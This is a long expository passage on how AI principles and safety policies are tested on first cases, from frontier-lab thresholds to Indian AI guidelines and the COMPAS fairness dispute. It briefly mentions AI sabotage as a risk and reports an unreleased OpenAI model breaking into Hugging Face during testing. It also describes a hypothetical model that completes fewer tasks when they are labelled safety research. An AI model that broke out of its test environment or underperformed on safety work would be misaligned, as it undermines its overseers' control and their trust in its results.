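| AI with wide access and heavy responsibilities could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and how the company monitors it |
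| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research, starting with AI research | Fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess the models' behaviour and publish reports |

ASL-3 remains the reference point for the two weapons thresholds, but Anthropic had to make different plans for the other two. It has also stopped prescribing lists of controls for future levels, which it found "overly rigid", and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about safety. This is probably the most general lesson it took from its experience with safety levels.

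### How the policies read in late 2026

Automated research has been much harder to define than weapons risk. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. An earlier wording could have meant either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, which are very different, and in April 2026 the company specified progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

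In July Anthropic had to revise the definition again because people had asked about a case it didn't settle. In that case, AI tools greatly speed up research, but other things, such as a chip shortage, slow it down by as much, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the threshold should capture self-reinforcing progress. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

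METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers can't check this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

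On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since this threshold also depends on where a whole research programme is heading, while the weapons threshold was about what one model could do for one kind of user.

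Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of the month so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Since April, the policy had explicitly allowed the company to pause even where no commitment required it.

OpenAI's framework ran into problems in a different domain, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments from the summer of 2026: an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the framework's Critical level. In the incident, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face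 breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin also reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company builds.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level in any domain. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

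The Hugging Face incident showed that safeguards at the point of release can come too late, which a first case in biology could not show. In 2025 OpenAI was guarding against a customer who would misuse a finished product, but the 2026 incident involved neither a customer nor a finished product.

### Facial recognition at Google and Microsoft

Companies had tested broader principles on their own products some years earlier. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against its work on a military drone project. It then set up a review process, with a team for everyday questions and a council of senior executives for the hardest ones. *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* (Walker, 2018) reported more than 100 reviews of products and deals. Reviewers assessed how large, severe and likely the best and worst outcomes were, and most projects went ahead.

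Facial recognition was the main exception that Google made public. It decided not to offer a general-purpose service, which customers could have used to identify anyone, until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. In 2019 it released a much narrower product that recognised celebrities in film and television. Google limited it to approved media companies, let celebrities opt out and commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy. Google had moved from deciding whether to offer the technology to deciding whose faces it could recognise, which customers could use it and for what purpose.

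Microsoft's decisions show the effect of the setting more clearly, because they all concerned the same technology. Menn (2019), in *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*, reported for Reuters that the company had refused to supply a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so it would wrongly flag more women and people from minorities. The company also declined to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country with a poor record on freedom. But it agreed to supply an American prison, where it thought the limited setting would contain the risk and the system would improve safety.

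Smith had set out six principles for facial recognition in December 2018. Some, including fairness, transparency and accountability, were already among Microsoft's general AI principles. He added "notice and consent" and "lawful surveillance", which make little sense for a product like a spelling checker. Working on one technology produced more specific rules, and it was not obvious that the company should extend them to its other technologies.

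Some later decisions did become general policy. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph. Crampton (2022) explained in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* that experts did not agree on what "emotions" were or on whether such guesses held up across regions and groups. Microsoft then decided to examine every system intended to infer emotions, whether or not it used faces. Its general standard also came to require evidence that a system is a valid solution to its intended problem.

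Some of the controls associated with facial recognition, the best-known case, began with another product. Microsoft had reviewed a service that imitates a person's voice and restricted who could buy it and for which purposes. It later applied similar limits to facial recognition.

These accounts come mostly from the companies, which choose which refusals to discuss. Outsiders rarely learn about the sales that reviewers approved after a close debate. The results were also not necessarily permanent. In February 2025, Google removed from its principles the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and some forms of surveillance.

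### Hundreds of thousands of small conflicts

Companies also write documents, often called model specifications, that tell their chatbots how to behave. A single detailed case would test these poorly, because a chatbot may have to apply any of the principles to any subject. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead generated more than 300,000 short scenarios. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, wanted to find places where a specification contradicts itself or leaves too much open to interpretation.

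The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in conversations with Claude, and paired them. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that a chatbot could not answer without giving up some of one value for the other. For example, a company might ask how to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets business success against social equity. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user already favored one of the two values.

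Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the standard deviation to measure the spread of the scores. For example, if all twelve models score 3 on social equity, the standard deviation is 0. If ten score 5 and two score 1, it is about 1.5, and if six score 6 and six score 0, it is 3, the maximum. More than 70,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement.

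Disagreement is a useful signal because a clear rule should lead different models to similar answers. If the models disagree, the specification may allow both answers, or two of its principles may conflict. The researchers checked this with five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification. Scenarios in which all five models broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common where disagreement was high. When every model fails, the cause is more likely to be the specification than a flaw in one model. For example, when a request might or might not be innocent, assuming that users have good intentions can conflict with avoiding harm.

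This method comes closer to testing principles than most of the pilots by public bodies did, because its findings concern the wording. New York's task force could have used something like it without any agency's permission. But models from two companies may disagree because they are following different specifications, and if all twelve models give the same bad answer, the method doesn't detect the problem. Drafters can use disagreements to find passages to check, but a person still has to read each passage and decide whether it needs changing.

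Such scenarios are even weaker evidence about real deployment. The researchers built every one to contain a conflict, so the total of 70,000 doesn't show how often users ask such hard questions. A model wrote the requests, whereas people used the chatbots in NIST's proxy scenarios. Real people may describe their dilemmas less neatly, or reveal the important fact only in their fifth message. Nobody acted on the answers, so the scenarios could not show whether a small business followed the pricing advice, whether customers in a poorer region suffered, or whether anyone would have handled their complaint.

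The grading is also uncertain, because the three models that judged whether answers complied with the specification agreed only moderately. Some of that disagreement may itself be evidence that the specification is ambiguous, since judges can't apply an ambiguous rule consistently. But some of it is probably ordinary error, and testing more scenarios won't remove errors that the judges share.

### When the description of a task changes the result

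A large set of scenarios can still mislead if they are all of one kind. Suppose a company gives a model two sets of coding tasks that are equally hard and need the same skills, but describes one as research on making AI more capable and the other as safety research. If the model completes 30 of 100 graded items under the first description and 20 under the second, the safety description alone has reduced the number it completes by a third.

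If the company had tried only the first set, its result would have been accurate for capabilities tasks but wrong for safety tasks. Tests on an earlier model might not have revealed the problem either, because the next model may respond to the two descriptions differently. A company that relies on a first case therefore needs to repeat it under other descriptions and whenever the model changes.

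## What can one case show about the others?

The Digi Yatra evaluation covered one airport scheme and then made recommendations for every kind of facial recognition. Whether it could safely generalize depends on the external validity of its findings, meaning how far they hold in other cases. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a single well-chosen case can support a broad conclusion, because they want to explain wars and revolutions in general but can study only a few closely.

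### Kinds of case

*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) describes seven kinds of case. Typical, diverse, extreme and deviant cases are the most useful for thinking about AI pilots. In the 1970s, the political scientist Harry Eckstein proposed "crucial" cases, which are either most-likely or least-likely. A claim should hold in a most-likely case if it holds anywhere, and is likely to fail in a least-likely one. For the claim that a list of AI principles is adequate, a most-likely case is one where the principles are easy to apply well, and a least-likely case is one where that is hard.

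The examples in the table come from an imaginary government with 200 AI systems, most of which sort documents or answer routine questions.

| Kind of case | What defines it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | It fits the general pattern | Software that sorts incoming letters |
| Diverse | Two or more cases that cover the whole range | A letter sorter, a benefits calculator and a police camera |
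| Extreme | It is far from the average on some measure | The chatbot with the most users |
| Deviant | It contradicts the general pattern | A letter sorter that draws hundreds of complaints |
| Most-likely (easy) | The claim should hold here if anywhere | A voluntary service with published rules |
| Least-likely (hard) | The claim should struggle here | A hidden camera whose subjects cannot refuse |

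An extreme case is not necessarily a hard one. Seawright and Gerring measure extremeness by how many standard deviations a case is from the average. On a scale of democracy from −10 to 10, for example, countries averaged 2.76 with a standard deviation of 6.92, so Saudi Arabia, at −10, was 12.76 points from the average, or 1.84 standard deviations. This calculation requires measuring only one variable and needs no theory. The chatbot in the table may have millions of users and still be an easy test of the principles, because anyone who gets a poor answer can phone the office.

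Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that extreme cases often reveal more than typical ones because they involve more people and more of the basic mechanisms at work. Seawright and Gerring also recommend extreme cases for exploring a subject, but warn against treating them as representative. An extreme pilot could therefore help discover a missing principle, but may not give a good estimate of how often the existing principles fail.

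People often choose a case because they can afford it, know the field or have access. Seawright and Gerring accept these reasons as legitimate but point out that they give no methodological reason to prefer one case to another. Anyone who has chosen a case for convenience should at least work out afterwards how it compares with the rest. NITI Aayog, which was already helping to build Digi Yatra, could have compared it with the 17 public facial recognition systems in its own annex.

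Choosing a case at random would avoid favouritism, but it works badly with small numbers. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases from a population whose true average was 0.5. The samples averaged 0.508 overall, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.128, so about a third of them probably missed the true average by more than that. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the standard deviation fell to 0.009. A government that runs only one pilot has no other cases to balance an unrepresentative one.

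The rule for choosing a case therefore matters a good deal. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used simulations to compare rules for selecting a few cases, and found that they differed greatly in how reliably they led to valid conclusions about causes. But such rules usually assume that researchers know the whole population they are choosing from, and *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* calls this a big assumption for many topics in political science. It is a big assumption for AI too, because a government without a register of its AI systems can't say which of them is typical.

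### The dispute over single cases

Flyvbjerg's teachers told him that nobody can generalise from a single case. He quotes a dictionary of sociology's claim that a case study "cannot provide reliable information about the broader class". In the 1960s Donald Campbell, an influential writer on research design, dismissed studies of one case as almost worthless to science. A single case seemed to give one result that could be explained in any number of ways.

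By 1975 Campbell had changed his mind and argued that a theory about one place also implies dozens of other things about that place, and that a careful researcher will drop the theory if most of them turn out to be false. A single pilot likewise allows several checks, because it can show whether staff understood the consent rule, whether anyone deleted the data and whether complaints reached a person who could act on them.

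Flyvbjerg goes further and writes that "one can often generalize on the basis of a single case", depending on the case and how it was chosen. One of his examples is a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents were damaging workers' brains. It looked for a workplace that met every safety rule on cleanliness and air quality, rather than taking a representative sample of local workplaces. If workers had brain damage even there, workers at less careful firms probably had it too. But finding healthy workers there would have taught the clinic little about those firms.

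This workplace was a least-likely case for the claim that solvents cause brain damage, and a most-likely case for the opposite claim, that people can work with solvents safely. Flyvbjerg notes that the label depends on the claim as well as the case. The AI Airlock's readiness filter favoured well-prepared companies, so it similarly produced most-likely cases for the claim that companies can follow the rules.

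Flyvbjerg also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white. Similarly, one pilot could refute the claim that a list of AI principles tells officials what to do in every situation, but few drafters would claim that much. They are more likely to say that the list works well enough in most situations, which a single failure can't refute.

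Crucial cases are also hard to identify in advance. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of urban planning because rational planning was unusually strong there. He reasoned that if planners gave way to powerful interests even in Aalborg, they would probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he realised that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere. Aalborg was therefore an extreme case, with strong planners and strong opponents, and could not support his planned inference. He had known more about planning than about local power because researchers had studied planning more. Hertog calls the older grounds for choosing cases "relatively hazy" because they rest on such judgements about what is likely.

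People who choose AI pilots could easily make the same mistake. For example, a city might pick its library service as an easy case and discover halfway through that the police regularly ask for borrowing records.

Methodologists still disagree about how much one case can prove. In *Designing Social Inquiry*, King, Keohane and Verba asked all empirical researchers to think like statisticians. McKeown (1999) replied in *Case Studies and the Statistical Worldview* that this way of thinking cannot account for the importance researchers sometimes attach to a single case. Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen have more recently argued that most-likely and least-likely cases make no sense for process tracing, in which a researcher follows the steps from a cause to its result within a case.

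Some of a pilot's findings don't seem to depend on how easy the case was. Suppose an official traces a confusing refusal letter to an office rule, and the rule to a principle containing a word that two departments read in opposite ways. That word is ambiguous whether the pilot took place in a library or a police station. The difficulty of the case matters much more when somebody argues that the principles must be good because the project passed.

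### Why an easy pass counts for little

Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, explains that the reasoning behind crucial cases is implicitly Bayesian. Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief after new evidence. For a pilot that passes, it is:

P(adequate | pass) = P(pass | adequate) × P(adequate) ÷ P(pass)

The left-hand side is the probability that the principles are adequate, given that the project passed. It equals the chance that the project would pass if the principles were adequate, multiplied by the chance, before the pilot, that they were adequate, and divided by the overall chance of a pass.

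The figures in this example are invented. Someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a list of principles is adequate. In an easy case, adequate principles pass 95 per cent of the time and inadequate ones 80 per cent, because the project would treat people reasonably well under almost any principles. In a hard case, adequate principles pass 70 per cent of the time and inadequate ones only 20 per cent.

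If 100 adequate and 100 inadequate lists of principles were tested on the easy case, 95 adequate lists and 80 inadequate ones would pass. If we know only that a list passed, the chance that it is adequate is therefore 95 in 175, or about 54 per cent. Five adequate lists and 20 inadequate ones would fail, so after a failure the chance is 5 in 25, or 20 per cent.

In the hard case, 70 adequate lists and 20 inadequate ones pass, so a pass raises the chance that a list is adequate to 70 in 90, or about 78 per cent. Thirty adequate lists and 80 inadequate ones fail, so a failure lowers that chance to 30 in 110, or about 27 per cent.

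| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate principles pass | 95% | 70% |
| Inadequate principles pass | 80% | 20% |
| Belief before the pilot | 50% | 50% |
| Belief after a pass | 54% | 78% |
| Belief after a failure | 20% | 27% |

A failure in the easy case is very informative, but only 25 of the 200 lists fail. The other 175 pass, and their writers learn almost nothing from it. Averaged over all 200 lists, the easy case changes the belief by 7.5 percentage points and the hard case by 25. A project that everyone expects to succeed is therefore a weak test, because it would probably succeed even with bad principles.

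Running more easy pilots makes up for this only slowly. It would take eight easy passes in a row to raise the belief above the 78 per cent that a single hard pass gives. Even that assumes each pilot is a separate test. If pilots at eight airports all pass because passengers can opt out, they have tested the same thing eight times.

The starting belief also matters. A critic who gives the principles only a 20 per cent chance of being adequate would move to about 23 per cent after a pass in an easy case and 47 per cent after a pass in a hard one. A successful easy pilot may therefore do little to persuade a government's critics.

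Levy calls the argument from a least-likely case the "Sinatra inference", after the song about making it in New York. In his account, success in such a case should change a belief substantially, while failure should change it only modestly. In the example, failure lowered the belief more than modestly, from 50 to 27 per cent, because adequate principles usually passed that case. If adequate principles passed only 30 per cent of the time and inadequate ones 5 per cent, a pass would raise the belief from 50 to 86 per cent and a failure would lower it only to 42. A pilot can therefore be so hard that the drafters learn little from a failure. They need a case in which adequate and inadequate principles would get clearly different results.

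Levy adds that a single case is a good test only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions and the researcher states in advance what evidence would count against it. Many AI pilots would fail this requirement. If the organisers decide what counts as a pass after the pilot, good and bad principles will both pass nearly every time, and the result won't distinguish between them, however hard the case was.

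Researchers have to test a theory on cases they didn't use to build it. If drafters had lending in mind when they wrote a fairness principle, a lending pilot isn't a fresh test of it.

A hard case provides even stronger evidence if the rival explanation predicts the opposite result. Levy's example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. In such a crisis, one would expect a government to act as a single rational decision-maker, with little influence from the routines and rivalries of its departments. Allison's evidence appeared to contradict many predictions of the rational model and to fit explanations based on those routines and rivalries, which made scholars take departmental politics more seriously in general. The same finding would not have been surprising in a study of an ordinary budget. With AI pilots, the usual rival explanation for a pass is that conscientious people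 ran the project and would have behaved well anyway. A pass by a team with no particular interest in ethics would be harder to explain that way.

Easy cases are still useful. Levy describes the "plausibility probe", a small preliminary study that helps researchers sharpen an idea or fix their measurements before a proper test. Many AI pilots are of this kind, and an easy case suits them because organisers can find faults such as an incomplete form before they assess something like a police system. But Levy also reports a colleague's remark that researchers like the label because it is "a cop-out". If organisers would have described a failed pilot as a rehearsal, they should not call it a test because it succeeded.

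### When a hard case tests the wrong thing

The calculation rests on the assumptions that "the principles are adequate" is a single claim and that whatever makes the principles succeed or fail in later cases is also present in the pilot. Either assumption may be false when the principles are about different things.

Suppose several hospitals pool their records so software can look for patients who might join a cancer trial. This is a hard case for privacy because the records are sensitive, many staff need to see them, and removing a patient's name may not hide someone with a rare disease. If the project passes, and would probably have failed under a weaker privacy principle, confidence in the principle tested might reasonably rise from 50 to 78 per cent, as in the table.

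Suppose the same list also includes the principle that people must be able to appeal against decisions. The software only suggests names to doctors and no patient receives a refusal, so nobody appeals during the pilot. The appeals principle would pass whether it was good or useless. All 200 imaginary lists pass, 100 adequate and 100 inadequate, so the belief that the list is adequate stays at 50 per cent. A benefits office designing an appeals procedure can learn nothing about it from the hospitals' success.

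The result also supports the list as a whole less strongly than a headline would suggest. If the two principles are independent, the pilot raises the chance that both are adequate from 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5) to 39 per cent (0.78 × 0.5). The hospitals could truthfully announce that the principles had passed a demanding test, even though the test was demanding for only one of them.

Even for the same principle, a pass in one use case may not apply to another. The hospitals' main privacy problem is stopping staff and outsiders from identifying patients. At an airport, it may be stopping a security agency from keeping travellers' facial data. Digi Yatra was a fairly easy case overall, but it was hard on this point.

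Levy would have the organisers ask what their pilot is a case of. The hospital project is a case of many people sharing sensitive records for a purpose that most patients would support. It can support conclusions about other projects of that kind, perhaps including some outside medicine, but not about cases where a public body refuses someone money.

### How early sites misled an energy programme

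Researchers can seldom measure how much early cases differ from later ones, because they rarely test the same thing in enough places. In the 1980s, researchers evaluating job training in the United States approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed to take part. Critics suspected that those 16 were unusual, but the samples were too small to show whether they were.

The best measurement comes from trials on household electricity use. The company Opower worked with utilities to send customers letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. At nearly every site, it randomly chose which households received the letters, and the rest served as a control group. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collects the results of 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

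At the first ten sites, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7 per cent. Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households from those sites to predict the average result at the next 101. Conditions should have been favourable for prediction because the samples were huge, the ten sites were in different parts of the country, and the letters were much the same everywhere.

At the later sites they reduced it by 1.26 per cent on average. Allcott used two statistical methods to predict this figure, and both predictions were too high, by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. Predictions from the early sites therefore overstated the later savings by between a third and a half. For a national programme, this would have meant overestimating the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

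The sites differed for several reasons:

- Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly.
- Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had more electricity to save, and added other customers later.
- Utilities owned by investors mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers tended to respond less.

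This could happen without anyone cheating. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Starting with heavy users was deliberate and sensible, because it saved the most electricity per letter. The differences between utilities were mostly unplanned. According to the company's president, neither Opower nor the utilities knew at the start how the results would vary between places.

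Allcott's two methods had already adjusted for known differences between households, and one of the adjustments made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the first ten sites. The later sites had more of these homes, so adjusting for heating raised the forecast, but the real savings were lower. The household data largely left out what made the early sites different. Adding information about the utilities, such as their size and ownership, explained just under a third of the decline in savings over time.

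Even the 111 sites together were not a fair sample of the country. Applying their average to every large utility gave national savings of $1.80 billion in the first year, but allowing for the known differences between utilities reduced this to $1.45 billion. Allcott also calculated that a random selection of sites would have predicted the overall average better than the same number of early volunteers. This is compatible with Seawright and Gerring's warning about small random samples, because random selection removes a consistent tilt towards favourable sites but leaves chance variation, which is large with only one or two cases.

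### What carries over to AI pilots

The qualities that lead an agency to join a trial can also help it do well. An agency that volunteers to test AI principles may have good records, a manager who cares about the subject and staff with time to fill in forms, all of which would help it to pass. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would repeat the bias, and comparing agencies by size or budget might not reveal it. The World Bank's *Towards a more systematic approach to external validity* notes that it is notoriously difficult to observe every characteristic that matters.

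Allcott also gives a medical example that is closer to AI pilots than the electricity example. In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low previous death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But a later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, and for some patients and hospitals, drugs might have been the better treatment. A regulator that tests a safeguard only with its most capable companies and then recommends it to all of them takes a similar risk.

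We cannot conclude from the size of Opower's error that AI pilots also overstate the value of principles by a third. Opower sent nearly the same letter everywhere and measured the result with an electricity meter, whereas principles change as people apply them. In Singapore's Veritas project, for example, each bank chose its own measure of fairness. Two successful pilots may therefore have tested different requirements under the same name. Public bodies also ran their AI pilots without control groups of similar projects that did not use the principles, so even a good outcome may have had nothing to do with the principles.

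The direction of the error is uncertain too. Allcott points out that organisations willing to try something new may already have good programmes, so another would add little. A hospital with a strong ethics committee might get almost no benefit from a new list of AI principles, while a careless company required to follow it might improve a lot. Pilots with willing partners could then make compliance look easier than it is and the principles look less useful than they are.

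Opower's case also differs because the national saving depended on the letters' average effect, so a few towns where they did nothing hardly mattered. A list of principles can work well on average and still omit the most important harm in an unusual application. In a government with 200 AI systems, a random sample of five would have a 2.5 per cent chance of including that application.

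## Does the first case bias the principles that follow?

A government can draw the wrong conclusion from a pilot without changing its principles. For instance, if India misjudged facial recognition in general based on its airport evaluation, a second evaluation, of police cameras, could correct the mistake.

An early case can also change the principles themselves, which is harder to undo. Suppose a benefits office does so well in its pilot that the government rewrites "AI systems must be accountable" as "officials must give written reasons for every refusal". The new rule works for offices that refuse claims, but it doesn't cover a police camera, which makes no refusals. By the time someone notices, the government may have built forms, software and training courses around the new wording. This lasting influence is called lock-in, and it can happen in four ways.

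| Route | What outlasts the first case | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Phrases that drafters wrote with the case in mind | The phrases reappear in a broader text, and earlier drafts lack them |
| Metrics | A measure or a dataset | People keep using it after they know it fits badly |
| Tools | Software, forms or technical designs | Later projects change to suit the tool |
| Seats | The people who worked on the case | They write the later rules, while other affected groups have no place |

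Similarity between the first case and the later principles is weak evidence of bias on its own, because almost every list of AI principles includes fairness. Singapore's Veritas project started with fairness, but its principles already covered ethics, accountability and transparency. The evidence is stronger when a change appears only after the first case, can be traced from that case into the later text, and would have been unlikely without it.

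### How India's national principles came from finance

In January 2025, an Indian government subcommittee published draft guidelines with eight principles, including transparency, accountability, and privacy and security (Mandal and Rishikaa, 2025, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). According to *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Sridhar, 2025), the draft drew on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from Indian industry bodies. The draft received more than 2,500 responses, and in July the information technology ministry appointed a committee to review them and write the final version.

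In August a different committee, set up by India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published seven principles for AI in finance, which it called "sutras". In November the *India AI Governance Guidelines* replaced the eight draft principles with these seven, keeping the same titles and order.

Matthan (2025) wrote in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the national committee had agreed unanimously to use the finance principles, with slight modifications. He had served on both committees, as had three others, including Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the national one. Half of the finance committee's eight members therefore helped to write the national guidelines. This is clear evidence for the first and last routes, wording and seats.

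The table compares both texts with the list that NITI Aayog published in 2021.

| Subject | NITI Aayog, February 2021 | Finance, August 2025 | National, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No separate principle | Comes first, since the sector looks after people's money | Comes first, for everyone who builds, supervises or uses AI |
| Human control | No separate principle | Humans have final authority and can override AI | Humans have final control "as far as possible" |
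| Innovation | No separate principle | Takes priority over restraint, other things being equal | The same |
| Fairness | Two principles, on equality and on non-discrimination | Unbiased outcomes and wider access to finance | Unbiased outcomes, including for marginalised communities |
| Accountability | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys the system | Whoever deploys the system, fully | Depends on function, risk and due diligence |
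| Openness | Records available for outside audit where possible | Disclosures, and outcomes that the deployer understands | Explanations for users and regulators where feasible |
| Safety | Monitoring, redress and compensation | Resilience, early warnings and energy efficiency | Much the same, with a preference for smaller models |
| Privacy | A separate principle | No separate principle | No separate principle |
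| Positive human values | A separate principle | No separate principle | No separate principle |

The national drafters noticed some of the assumptions specific to finance. A central bank supervises its banks, so it can hold a bank fully responsible for any AI the bank uses. Much of the economy has no such supervisor, and a product may pass through several companies before it reaches a user. The drafters therefore divided responsibility between developers and deployers. They also did not endorse the finance committee's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off failures, and replied that the rule of law was paramount.

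They kept "innovation over restraint" almost whole, including its key sentence: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." This principle's origin in finance is unusually easy to trace. The Reserve Bank of India had surveyed 612 institutions and found that only about a fifth used or were developing AI, mostly of simple kinds. Its committee reported that the surveys and its meetings had persuaded it to put special emphasis on innovation.

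The Internet Freedom Foundation, the digital rights group that had criticised NITI Aayog's evaluation, considered this the most consequential of the seven principles. In The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, it argued that the sentence creates a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain. Strictly, the sentence favours deployment only when other things are equal. But a regulator who doesn't know how harmful a system is will often struggle to say whether they are, and the principle then pushes that regulator towards deployment. This is easier to accept for a bank, which can refund a wrong charge, than for the police, who can't undo an arrest.

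The finance report may not fully explain the emphasis on innovation. The government already favoured innovation, and the January draft had its own principle of inclusive and sustainable innovation. But Sridhar noted that the same draft repeatedly made minimising harm the "core focus" of regulation, so the finance report probably did shift the emphasis. The drafters may also have picked the finance list because it already had the emphasis they wanted, and used its wording for a decision they would have made anyway. The principle has lasted so far. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February, repeats the key sentence word for word.

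Privacy, by contrast, was a separate principle in 2021 and in the January draft, but was dropped when the drafters switched to the finance list. The firms the central bank surveyed had nonetheless named data privacy among their main risks. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 may have made a separate principle look unnecessary, and the national guidelines do discuss privacy elsewhere. But the Act lets the government exempt its own agencies, where a privacy principle would have been most useful.

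Technical tools are a weaker example of the first case's influence. The national drafters suggested adapting the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system for sharing data with people's consent that India first used in finance, to the training of AI models. They warned that this adaptation could reduce a model's performance and would do little about harm from a finished model. The January draft, which came before the finance report, had already promoted tools of this sort.

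In its comments on that draft, the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, argued that AI systems for scoring borrowers and for diagnosing disease both make predictions but can do different kinds of harm and need different tests. The drafters could answer that principles are supposed to be broader than tests. That answer works well for "accountability", which they adapted, but less well for a rule about which side to favour in a close case.

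### What the facial recognition test left behind

The facial recognition test had no visible influence on the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which do not mention facial recognition, Digi Yatra, or NITI Aayog's 2021 principles. The guidelines instead use examples from deepfakes, copyright, stock trading, and radiology software that could be misused to find out the sex of a foetus.

The drafters were probably familiar with NITI Aayog's work. According to CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, Ravindran and his team had contributed to both of NITI Aayog's 2021 papers, and two NITI Aayog fellows sat on the drafting committee with him. The drafters recommended complaints procedures, audits and representative Indian data, as the Digi Yatra evaluation had, but many other AI frameworks do too, so the overlap isn't evidence of influence. None of the evaluation's distinctive findings reappears.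 These were about who may consent for another adult, who may change the deletion setting, and when a security agency may have a passenger's face.

India's experience counts against any strong claim that the first case shapes whatever principles follow. India published the final version of its first test, the airport evaluation, in April 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had adopted principles from another sector's committee. The more obvious failure was that the new principles did not use what the evaluation had found. A privacy principle covering security agencies would have made good use of those findings, but the new list had no privacy principle.

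### How one court tool became the standard test of fairness

Researchers who study fairness in algorithms have had the opposite problem, because they can't move on from their first case, COMPAS. American courts use this software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica published the scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It reported that the software had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

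Both could be right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with a short formula:

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Suppose PPV is 60 per cent and FNR is 35 per cent for two groups. If half of the first group and 40 per cent of the second reoffend, their FPRs are 43 and 29 per cent respectively. The tool is then equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure, PPV, but unequal by ProPublica's, FPR. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all three measures.

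The dispute gave researchers a hard problem to work on, along with free data about real people from ProPublica. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes the dataset as perhaps the most widely used in the field. Researchers used it to test new definitions of fairness and ways of achieving it, but apparently few had checked the data closely. ProPublica had meant to follow everyone for two years, but it applied the cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, so the dataset included too many people who did.

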